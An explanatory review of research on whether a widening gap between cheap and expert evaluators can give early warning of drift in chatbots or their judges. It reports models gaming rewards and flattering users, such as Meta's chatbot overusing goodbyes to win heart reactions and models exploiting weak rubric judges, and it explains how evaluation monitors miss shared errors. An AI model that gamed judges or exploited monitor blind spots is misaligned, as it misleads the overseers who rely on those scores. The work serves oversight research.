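# Disagreement between evaluator tiers as an early warning of model or feedback drift

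## Evaluator tiers, drift and the test of an early warning

Developers of AI systems such as chatbots rely on several kinds of evaluator to judge their systems. Users rate answers with a thumb or a heart. Paid crowd workers choose between two answers. Other AI models score thousands of answers, and specialists such as doctors or programmers read a small number closely. These groups differ in knowledge and cost, and they often disagree. The question is whether a change in how much they disagree can warn developers of trouble before the usual tests do.

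In an invented example, a company updates its chatbot and asks users and experts to judge the same answers, 1,000 from the old version and 1,000 from the new. Both groups approved of 70% of the old answers. Users approve of 78% of the new ones, but experts approve of only 62%. Scores on the company's benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers, have not changed. The chatbot may have picked up a habit that pleases users without helping them. The experts may have become stricter. Or people may have started to ask harder questions, on which users overlook mistakes that experts catch. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the benchmark scores do not help the company choose between them.

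An evaluator tier is a group of human or automated evaluators with similar expertise, time and cost per judgement. The lower tier, here the users, is cheaper and less expert than the upper tier, which judges a sample of the same items. An automated judge can belong to either tier. For example, a large model may be the upper tier when paired with a small model and the lower tier when paired with a physician.

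### How judgements train and check a language model

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate answers that people have written. Human judgement matters most at the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. This stage relies on comparisons because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on these choices to give every answer a score *r*. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give an even chance, and a one-point lead for A gives a 73% chance that people prefer it. An algorithm then adjusts the language model towards answers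 with high scores, with a penalty for changing too much from the model at the start of this stage.

Only differences between scores count in this formula. Adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing, so subtracting one reward model's average score from another's gives a meaningless number. Developers instead compare reward models by win rate, which is how often each model scores the new version's answer higher than the old version's.

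Other AI models can replace the annotators, and in mathematics or coding a program can check the final answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the scores from all of these as proxy rewards, which a model learns to raise and which stand in for the quality developers want.

Developers also use similar judgements to check a finished model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of them for Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators rank answers and reward models learn from the rankings, while smaller models learn to predict whether a user will carry on talking or leave a thumbs-up. The team tests a new version on benchmarks and reward-model win rates, and then in an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version for a week while another group keeps the old one. The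 benchmarks and the A/B test are downstream evaluations, which the team runs separately from the feedback process.

In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, an expert took over an hour on average to grade a single comparison. An automated grader was faster and cheaper, and agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Automated judges also differ in price. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) puts one call to a cheap judge at $0.000195 and one call to a strong judge at $0.00156, eight times as much. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that weak judges remain common in training partly because of cost. Its weak judge matched a reference panel on 76–82% of verdicts, and its strong judge on 92%.

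The obvious compromise is to let the cheap tier judge everything and the costly tier a sample. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how large that sample should be if the aim is the most precise estimate of the upper tier's average score for a given budget. With a constant sampling rate, the best share is

√[ (c_lower / c_upper) × E / (V − E) ]

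where the *c* terms are the costs per judgement, *V* is the variance of the upper tier's scores and *E* is the lower tier's mean squared error against them. Suppose *E* is a fifth of *V*. If the upper tier costs eight times as much, it should judge about 18% of items; if it costs a hundred times as much, 5%. Once *E* comes close to *V* the cheap scores are no help, and the upper tier should judge everything. In practice small samples can go a long way: *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports 94% accuracy in ranking systems with costly labels on 5% of items, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling them all.

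Angelopoulos and colleagues use an estimate that corrects the lower tier's scores by the difference between the tiers on the items that both judged. A developer who follows this procedure already has the difference that an early warning would need, and only has to plot it over time. However, a sample large enough to give a good average over a quarter may be too small to show a change from week to week.

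### Model drift, feedback drift and data drift

Model drift is a change over time in the outputs of the system being judged, whether from training or from an update. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly queries to 189 access points from ten providers over more than four months, and the results suggest that undisclosed changes are pervasive. The changes can also be large. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of ChatGPT-5 run through the same programming interface in August and October 2025. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much behaviour that the test classes as negative as behaviour it classes as positive, and in October the imbalance was about as large in the other direction. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a change in the test itself is an unlikely explanation.

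Feedback drift is a change over time in how evaluators judge the same outputs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) isolated it by keeping a pool of machine-learning research proposals fixed and replacing each of three automated judges with its next version. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of its top-30% selection changed. Its average score moved by less than half a standard deviation, so a team that monitored only the average would have missed most of the change.

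Data drift is a change over time in the prompts or other inputs to a system. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tracked it over about a year of real conversations with OpenAI's models, divided into twelve "months". They trained two copies of a small model, one on months 0 to 3 and the other on months 0 to 7, then gave both the prompts from month 7. The model trained on the older data lost 53% of its comparisons with the other and tied 15%.

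Published usage is looser than these definitions. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses "judge drift" for any loss of agreement between an automated judge and people, even if the judge stays the same and only the conversations have shifted. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) counts a shift in users' inputs as model drift. Identifying the cause matters because rolling back a healthy chatbot does not fix a judge that has changed, but a wider gap between tiers does not by itself identify the cause. Li distinguishes a changed judge from a changed system by having the current judge regularly rescore anchor items, which have trusted verdicts. The items and their verdicts stay fixed, so only a change in the judge can alter the result.

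### Reward hacking and sycophancy

Training on feedback directly causes some model drift. In reward hacking, the model raises its measured reward without improving the quality that the reward stands for, or even while lowering it. Wang and colleagues explain that high scores and real quality tend to go together early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score is a poor guide to quality.

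*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a plain case of this at Meta. The team trained a chatbot partly to attract the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users can leave on a message. In a live test, the most strongly optimised version drew 28% more Love reactions than the baseline, but its score from a helpfulness model trained on expert annotators' preferences fell by 16%. Users often leave a heart as a conversation closes, and the chatbot began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!", sometimes when there was no reason to end the conversation. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. This is close to the invented example, except that a model stood in for the experts and users leave a Love reaction on only about one message in a thousand.

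OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sycophancy is a likely source of disagreement between users and experts, because it flatters the users. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares the same model under different instructions. When told to put accuracy before agreement, the model scored 81.9% on factual questions under repeated challenge, against 59.6% without special instructions, but users found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. The ratings came from separate tasks, in which users discussed policy or got feedback on an email, so users were not rating the factual answers.

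In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. This preference seems to have a limit. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated neutral or affirming answers higher than critical ones, but ratings fell again when the validation became excessive. Naveed and Fain found no significant advantage for their openly sycophantic versions over the ordinary model. A gap between user and expert ratings may therefore open as a model goes from candid to agreeable, then stop growing even if the model becomes more sycophantic.

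### Measuring disagreement

The disagreement rate is the share of items on which two evaluators or tiers give different verdicts, whatever the direction. The tier gap is the lower tier's average score minus the upper tier's on the same items, and it has a sign: above zero, the cheaper evaluators are the more generous. With verdicts of approve or reject, let *b* be the share of items that only the lower tier approves and *c* the share that only the upper tier approves. The disagreement rate is *b* + *c* and the tier gap is *b* − *c*, so the gap can widen while the disagreement rate stays level. The approval rates in the invented example are compatible with exactly that:

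| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 600 | 600 |
| Both reject | 200 | 200 |
| Only users approve | 100 | 180 |
| Only experts approve | 100 | 20 |
| Disagreement rate | 20% | 20% |
| Tier gap | 0 points | +16 points |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Cohen's kappa, in the last row, corrects for how often two evaluators would agree by chance. It equals (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, an automated grader and human experts gave the same verdict 96.2% of the time. Their pass rates were 69.1% and 69.9%, so two graders passing work at random at those rates would agree 0.691 × 0.699 + 0.309 × 0.301 = 57.6% of the time. Kappa is then (0.962 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or 0.91.

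Kappa is a better measure of agreement than the raw percentage, but it is no better at detecting a one-sided shift. In the invented example, kappa rises slightly because the approval rates of users and experts have moved apart and chance agreement has fallen.

The same is true of marks on a scale. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares AI graders with teaching assistants on student projects marked out of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash differed from the assistants' marks by an average of 14.0 and 13.9 points. Haiku's marks averaged 6.3 points below the assistants' and Gemini's averaged 10.2 below, so more of Gemini's error ran in one direction. GPT-6 Sol's average error and average shortfall were both 48.1 points, so it marked practically every project lower than the assistants did.

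### What would count as an early warning

A leading signal moves before the outcome of interest, a coincident signal moves with it and a lagging signal moves after it. Han and colleagues ran their versions side by side, so their result has no time order. The twelfth version of Meta's social chatbot offers better evidence on timing. Its reward-model win rate jumped to 70.7% on users' conversations but dropped to 43.7% on internal testers' conversations, and engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engage, fell by 2.9% in the A/B test. Nie and colleagues now treat such a divergence as a red flag. They may have been able to see it before the live test, because win rates are part of their offline checks, but they report the divergence and the fall in engagement together and adopted the rule afterwards. On that evidence the signal is coincident, though the evidence comes from a single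 episode, and both win rates came from reward models rather than from tiers of clearly unequal expertise.

The tier gap is an early warning only if it moves before a downstream evaluation does, which depends largely on how often each is measured. Bajaj notes that developers do not run the trusted human evaluation alongside training. A gap that a team calculates every day will give an earlier signal than a benchmark it runs once at the end, simply because the gap is measured sooner. Comparing the gap with a downstream evaluation run at regular intervals is a harder test. *EvalStop* (2026) halts a training run after several declines in a row on such an evaluation, and in simulation it wrongly halted only 1.5% of healthy runs. The training curves were synthetic, so real runs may be messier.

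Lead time is how much earlier one signal raises an alarm than another when both are set to the same false-alarm rate. The comparison is meaningless unless the rates match, because an oversensitive alarm will go off early whether or not anything has changed. Li tested a common industry method that repeats a significance test every time a new score arrives. It raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. A more conservative detector stayed within its false-alarm limit but caught a real change of judge only 8% of the time.

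The gap also has to show something that the upper tier's scores don't show on their own, which is easy to overlook because the gap is calculated partly from those scores. In the invented example, half of the 16 points come from the fall in the experts' approval from 70% to 62%, so a developer who plotted only the experts' approval would also have seen a problem. If the users' approval had stayed at 70%, the gap would have shown only the fall in the experts' approval. The users' ratings are useful only if they change the decision. For instance, a batch of hard questions might lower both tiers' approval by the same amount, which would set off an alarm on the experts' scores but leave the gap unchanged. A direct test would run one alarm on the gap and another on the experts' scores, using the same expert-judged items, and compare which goes off first at the same false-alarm rate.

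## What a gap between evaluators can reveal in theory

Suppose that every answer has a true quality and that an evaluator's score is this quality plus an error. Let Q be the average quality of the answers under review, and let e_L and e_U be the average errors of the lower and upper tiers. The tier gap is then

(Q + e_L) − (Q + e_U) = e_L − e_U

Subtracting one tier's score from the other's cancels out the quality of the output, so the gap reflects only differences in the tiers' errors. If a chatbot gets ten points worse and both tiers score it ten points lower, the gap stays the same, although the upper tier's average would show the decline.

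In the invented example, users approved of 78% of the new answers and experts approved of 62%. This 16-point gap doesn't show whether quality fell, rose or stayed level. If 62% of the answers deserved approval, quality fell and the users were 16 points too generous. If 78% deserved it, quality rose and the experts were 16 points too strict. If the true figure was still 70%, quality stayed level and each group was wrong by eight points.

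An error that both tiers make also cancels out of the gap. If each tier's error is the sum of a shared part s and a part of its own, then e_L = s + u_L and e_U = s + u_U, so the gap is u_L − u_U. For example, if users and experts both overrate confident answers by five points, those points cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

This assumes that the two tiers are trying to judge the same quality. Users who rate how pleasant an answer is will differ from doctors who rate how safe it is, even if nobody makes a mistake. The formula counts that difference as error relative to whichever quality the developer cares about.

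### How each kind of drift moves the gap

The gap is an average over prompts and answers. Let d(x, y) be the lower tier's error minus the upper tier's on answer y to prompt x. Let p(x) be the share of prompts that are x, and π(y | x) the probability that the system replies with y. Then, summing over all prompts and answers,

gap = Σ p(x) π(y | x) d(x, y)

Data drift changes p, model drift changes π and feedback drift changes d. A single series of gaps gives only the total. Suppose that a fifth of the prompts are hard, that users overrate answers to hard prompts by 20 points, and that nobody makes any other errors. The overall gap is four points, and any of three quite different changes would double it:

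| | Share of hard prompts | Gap on ordinary prompts | Gap on hard prompts | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Data drift: people ask more hard questions | 40% | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| Model drift: answers to hard questions become more persuasive but no better | 20% | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| Feedback drift: experts become four points stricter | 20% | 4 | 24 | 8 |

A developer who splits the gap by prompt type would recognise the data drift, because the gap within each type has not changed. Splitting does not, in general, separate model drift from feedback drift, because users who had become 20 points more generous on hard prompts would produce the same numbers as the more persuasive chatbot. Rescoring anchor items, as Li does, can separate the two. Examination boards use a similar check on their markers.

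Two drifts can also offset each other. If the share of hard prompts doubles while users become four points stricter about everything, the overall gap stays at four points.

### Disagreement within a panel of judges

The same reasoning applies to a panel of judges who score the same answer. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what disagreement within a panel can show. They write each judge's score as the sum of the answer's quality, an offset and an error. The offset is how generous that judge is on average towards answers to a given prompt. The error is the remainder, which varies from answer to answer.

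Suppose that there are J judges, that each judge's error has variance σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. A correlation of 0 means that errors on the same answer are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. Averaging the judges' scores leaves an error with variance

σ² × [ 1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J ]

Afrin and Shihab define disagreement as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean. If the judges have the same offsets, its expected value is

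σ² × (1 − ρ) (J − 1)/J

The two quantities always add up to σ². Error that the judges do not share produces disagreement, and averaging reduces it. Shared error produces no disagreement, and averaging leaves it in place. For three judges with an error variance of 1:

| Correlation between errors | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean error | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
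| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.1 |

As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, disagreement falls by nine-tenths while the variance of the panel's error almost triples. Adding judges would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.9 the variance cannot fall below 0.9 however large the panel. Disagreement falls when judges become more accurate, because σ² shrinks, but it also falls when they start to make the same mistakes. A developer who saw only the disagreement might therefore mistake shared errors for greater reliability.

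Disagreement can also rise because of an offset in one judge's scores. If a judge is unusually strict about medical questions, disagreement rises whenever people ask more medical questions, even though the strictness does not affect which of two answers to the same question scores higher.

A tier gap is the difference between two judges' offsets, averaged over prompts. Errors that average zero over the system's old answers don't affect it. They can start to affect it when training changes which answers the system gives, because the new answers may be concentrated where the lower tier is too generous.

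### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the judges' scores can recover the error the judges share. Suppose that three judges all give one answer 8 and another answer 4. The first answer may be better by four points. Or both may be worth 6, with every judge overrating the first by two points and underrating the second by two. The scores are the same in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from them which case is true.

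The general proof makes the same substitution. It takes any pattern of over- and underrating that averages zero across the answers to a prompt, adds it to the true qualities and subtracts it from every judge's errors. All the scores stay the same, so a larger panel or a longer record does not help find the shared error. That requires either evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about how the errors arise.

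An upper tier provides outside evidence for checking a lower tier. But the two tiers together also form a panel, so the proof applies to them too. If crowd workers and doctors both trust a fluent but wrong answer, their scores cannot reveal the mistake.

### When one stronger judge stands in for the truth

Developers rarely know an answer's true quality, so they often measure cheaper judges' errors against the score of one stronger judge. Afrin and Shihab show that this makes the cheaper judges appear to share an error even when they don't. If the stronger judge underrates an answer by two points, every cheaper judge appears to have overrated it by two, because the stronger judge's noise enters all the measured errors.

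Suppose three cheap judges have unrelated errors, each with variance 1, and the stronger judge's error has variance 0.5. When measured against the stronger judge, the cheap judges' errors will have a correlation of 0.33, although the true correlation is 0. The measured variance of the panel's mean error will be 0.83 instead of 0.33. Disagreement within the panel does not change, because it does not depend on the stronger judge.

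Adding a second reference judge, or anchor, corrects this. The developer measures the panel's error once against each anchor and calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements instead of the variance of one set, so noise that affects only one anchor averages out. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, where the true variance was 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.62 to 1.63 as they added noise, while the estimate from two anchors stayed between 0.62 and 0.63.

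The method works only if each anchor's errors average zero and are unrelated to the errors of the other anchor and the panel. That is most plausible when the anchors work in different ways, such as a program that checks the final answer and a model that reads the reasoning. Two reward models from different families may not meet these conditions. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank the answers in opposite orders. Developers also have no answer key for open-ended prompts.

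Using two anchors can also require a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a guaranteed limit on how far a panel can overrate the answer it selects. When they applied it to 80 pairs of answers to maths problems, the limit was no tighter than the scoring scale itself. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

If random noise in the upper tier averages zero, it makes the gap between tiers less precise but does not push it in either direction. A lasting bias in the upper tier shifts the gap just as an opposite bias in the lower tier would.

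### What happens as optimisation gets stronger

Reward hacking depends on selection. In a simple form of selection, a model writes K answers to a prompt and the one with the highest average score from a panel of evaluators is kept. Because an answer can win by being overrated as well as by being good, a larger K exploits the panel's mistakes more. Afrin and Shihab prove that, on average, the panel overrates the winner by at most the panel's mean offset plus √(2v log K). For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the panel's mean error. The bound does not cover errors with heavy tails.

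They tested this on real reward models, using a stronger reward model as the reference. With a panel of two, the largest panel error among the candidates averaged 0.17 for two candidates and 1.02 for 32, on a standardised scale. In a separate test, four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Using all four instead of one reduced the overrating of the winner by a third with one generator and by almost half with another, but the quality lost by choosing the wrong answer fell by only 10% and 16%. Each panel size used only one combination of reward models, so the choice of models may explain some of the difference.

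The paper reports only one disagreement figure from these tests, 0.176 against a predicted 0.147, and does not show how disagreement changes with K. Under the normal distribution that Afrin and Shihab use in their simulations, each judge's distance from the panel's mean is independent of that mean when the judges' errors have equal variances and correlations. Choosing the answer with the highest mean therefore does not change the expected disagreement, which would stay flat as K grew even though the panel overrated the winner more and more.

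A tier gap behaves differently if only the lower tier does the choosing. Suppose that quality has a variance of 1, that the error both tiers share has a variance of 0.5, and that the lower tier's own error also has a variance of 0.5, all normally distributed and independent. With 32 candidates, the winner's lower-tier score is about 2.9 above average. The surplus divides in proportion to the variances:

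| Part of the winner's surplus | Size | Included in the upper tier's score? |
|---|---|---|
| Real quality | 1.5 | Yes |
| Shared error | 0.7 | Yes |
| Lower tier's own error | 0.7 | No |

The gap widens by 0.7, compared with 0.2 with only two candidates. So the gap widens more under stronger optimisation, but it reflects only half the amount by which the lower tier overrates the winner.

The gap also widens here, while real quality improves by 1.5. Some widening is normal when a model is optimised for the cheaper evaluator's scores, and an alarm triggered by any widening would stop training that was still working. To choose a sensible threshold, a developer would need to know how far the gap widens in healthy runs.

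### Earlier experiments with reward-model ensembles

Researchers used disagreement between reward models as a sign of error several years before this analysis. An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task, usually on the same human choices. Researchers hope the members will agree where they have learned something reliable and differ where they haven't.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried to use disagreement within an ensemble to decide which comparisons to send to people. From each random batch of 16 pairs of summaries, their method picked the pair the ensemble disagreed on most, until it had chosen 4,096 pairs. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen pairs.

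To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human annotators with a model whose exact preferences they knew, and compared the ensemble's disagreement with its actual error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 for an ensemble of three and at most 0.36 for one of 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too alike, because each started as a copy of the same pretrained model with a new final layer. Some methods for detecting data drift avoid this problem by training classifiers to disagree.

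Afrin and Shihab ran a small experiment of the same kind, training a language model on either the prompts its judges disagreed on most or random prompts. Over three pairs of runs, the disputed prompts gave a slightly higher score, by 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. This interval is too wide to show whether training on disputed prompts helps.

Disagreement worked better as a penalty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models. They used either the lowest of the five scores as the reward or the average score minus an amount that grew with the models' disagreement. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement. When they selected the highest-reward answer from up to 12,500, neither method led to overoptimisation, in which the larger model's score falls while the reward keeps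 rising. In reinforcement learning, preventing overoptimisation also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

These results suggest that disagreement can identify answers that exploit one reward model's quirks. They provide less evidence about shared error, because the same larger model labeled the ensemble's training data and later judged the results. Its judgments defined the "truth", so the labels and the final test could not share a bias that departed from it.

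Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences instead and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. On ordinary test data, all 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate. During reinforcement learning on a summarisation task, they took new samples every 2,000 steps and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, most of all between reward models from different pretraining runs and when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was small.

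This is evidence that disagreement rises as a model moves away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues did not examine whether the rise came before a decline on a separate evaluation, so their results don't show whether disagreement gives early warning.

Some of the worst behaviour produced no useful disagreement because every member of the ensemble rewarded it. A chatbot trained for helpfulness began to write about half of its answers as lists, against roughly 8% in the human preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the original, while summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had pushed the outputs so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Average disagreement can therefore rise during training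 even while all the models reward a particular bad habit.

Models from different companies can have the same weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from the average verdict of four evaluators: itself and models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. Its accuracy on school maths problems rose at first, then fell with more training while the average verdict continued to improve.

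### How far models share their errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which compares 130 models, also reports that mistakes become more similar as capability increases.

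Kim and colleagues used models as automated judges, which marked other models' answers against their own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. If an update makes a chatbot's mistakes more like the judge's, the chatbot's score can go up even if its answers are no better.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the equivalent number of independent judges to nine models from seven families. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and keeping only the best model from each family did not help.

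Other panels had similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used five models with public weights, each with two prompts.

| Panel | Number of judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
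| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The most reliable methods Kohli tried for combining the panels' votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panels' accuracy and that of independent judges.

These figures concern judges within one panel. The tier gap depends on whether the lower tier's errors resemble the upper tier's, and Hossain and colleagues provide the most relevant measurements. They compared small open-weight judges with frontier judges, the leading commercial models, on pairs of answers with a known better choice. The table gives the average correlation between errors on a general test, RewardBench, and a safety test, PKU-SafeRLHF:

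| Pair of judges | RewardBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Two frontier models from different companies | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Two open-weight models | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| One frontier and one open-weight model | 0.07 | 0.17 |

This is encouraging for using the gap between a cheap judge and a strong one, but discouraging for using the gap between two frontier models. The correlation on RewardBench is low partly because the judges differ in accuracy. The frontier judges were wrong on 11% of pairs and the open-weight judges on 34%, so even if the open-weight judges had repeated every frontier error, the correlation could only have reached about 0.5. On the safety test, the error rates were nearly equal, at 32% and 35%, but the correlation was still only 0.17.

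However, these were fixed test items, and no model had been trained to score well with the judges. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models also looked different in many respects, but training still produced habits that all of them rewarded, so a low correlation before training may not last.

A panel's votes can become less correlated even as its decisions get worse. Hossain and colleagues constructed a case in which judges with the same bias failed together on some items. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the apparent number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority's decisions became less reliable.

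People seem more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. This is a reason to have people in the upper tier, but it does not show how much their errors differ from those of an automated lower tier.

### When the gap could move first

The gap can give early warning only if the system learns to exploit the lower tier before the upper one. This order is likely when the lower tier supplies the reward, because training then favours whatever raises the lower tier's scores and does not reward exploiting the upper tier's mistakes. Meta's chatbot that overused "bye" fits this description. The order is less certain if the developer also uses the upper tier's scores for training or to decide which version to keep. This favours versions that exploit either tier's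 errors, so the gap may narrow while quality falls.

The upper tier's errors must also be largely independent of the lower tier's, and a larger model of the same kind may not be independent enough. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their trained models with a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences as the ensemble, and with a general-purpose model not trained on those preferences. The general-purpose model detected more reward hacking. A developer who compared the ensemble only with the larger reward model would have seen a smaller gap, and might have seen it later.

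The last condition is that the team has no benchmark that measures the trait the system is exploiting and is run as often as the experts judge answers. Such a benchmark would probably show the problem at least as soon as the gap, without the uncertainty about which tier has changed. The gap has an advantage with traits that nobody thought to test. For example, a maths benchmark would not detect a chatbot that says goodbye too often, however frequently the team ran it.

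## Training runs scored by weak and strong automated judges

Researchers can test whether the gap between a weak judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores widens when the weak judge supplies the reward. They save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and use both judges to score answers from each one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for such studies in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and tracked its score while training language models against weaker proxies. The proxy reward kept rising after the gold score peaked. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose with the square root of the model's distance from its starting point, measured as KL divergence, and then declined. During the rise, doubling the gain took four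 times the distance, so most of the real improvement came early.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in *Rubric Dropout*, using recent language models as judges. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on rewards from GPT-4o-mini, which graded each answer against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria specific to the prompt. GPT-4o-mini marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, scored the same answers to questions outside the training set.

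On medical questions, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by 21.5 points between about step 200 and step 600. Yang and colleagues say the two scores rose together at first and then diverged, but they do not report when the gap began to widen, so these runs cannot be used to estimate lead time.

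They also draw no conclusions from the size of the gap. They infer hacking when the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's score falls, because a constant bias in either judge cannot produce that pattern. This precaution is sensible, but it rules out an early warning, because the stronger judge's score has to fall first and a developer who watched only that score would see the fall just as soon. *EvalStop* works similarly, with a benchmark in place of the judge.

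*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning, defines a measure that could respond sooner. It uses the first tenth of training to estimate how many points the proxy reward gains for each point of true reward, then subtracts the proxy gain expected at that rate from the actual proxy gain. For example, if the proxy gains two points per true point early on, and has later risen 10 points in total while the true reward has risen 3, the measure is 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. This allows for the ordinary widening of the gap in a healthy run, provided the first tenth of training is healthy and the ratio would otherwise stay the same.

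The size of the gap can also mislead a developer who is choosing between runs. Yang and colleagues' remedy for hacking is to hide a random part of each rubric at every training step. With a model of 4 billion parameters on the medical task, they compared two settings late in training:

| Share of criteria hidden | Stronger judge's score | Tier gap |
|---|---|---|
| About 30% | 23.9% | 43.2 points |
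| About 50% | 26.2% | 44.4 points |

The run with the narrower gap produced the worse model, at least in the stronger judge's view.

### Counting undeserved credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues looked at individual criteria as well as average scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded answers from every 25th step but did not affect training.

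Before training, the weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, taking the panel's majority as correct. The strong judge wrongly accepted about 5% in both subjects. To see whether the model was learning to exploit such mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

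A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but did not accept it at the previous checkpoint. Here is an invented example for an answer about a medicine:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Panel judges who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the usual dose | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Lists two side effects | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
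| Explains when to stop | 3 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 5 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |

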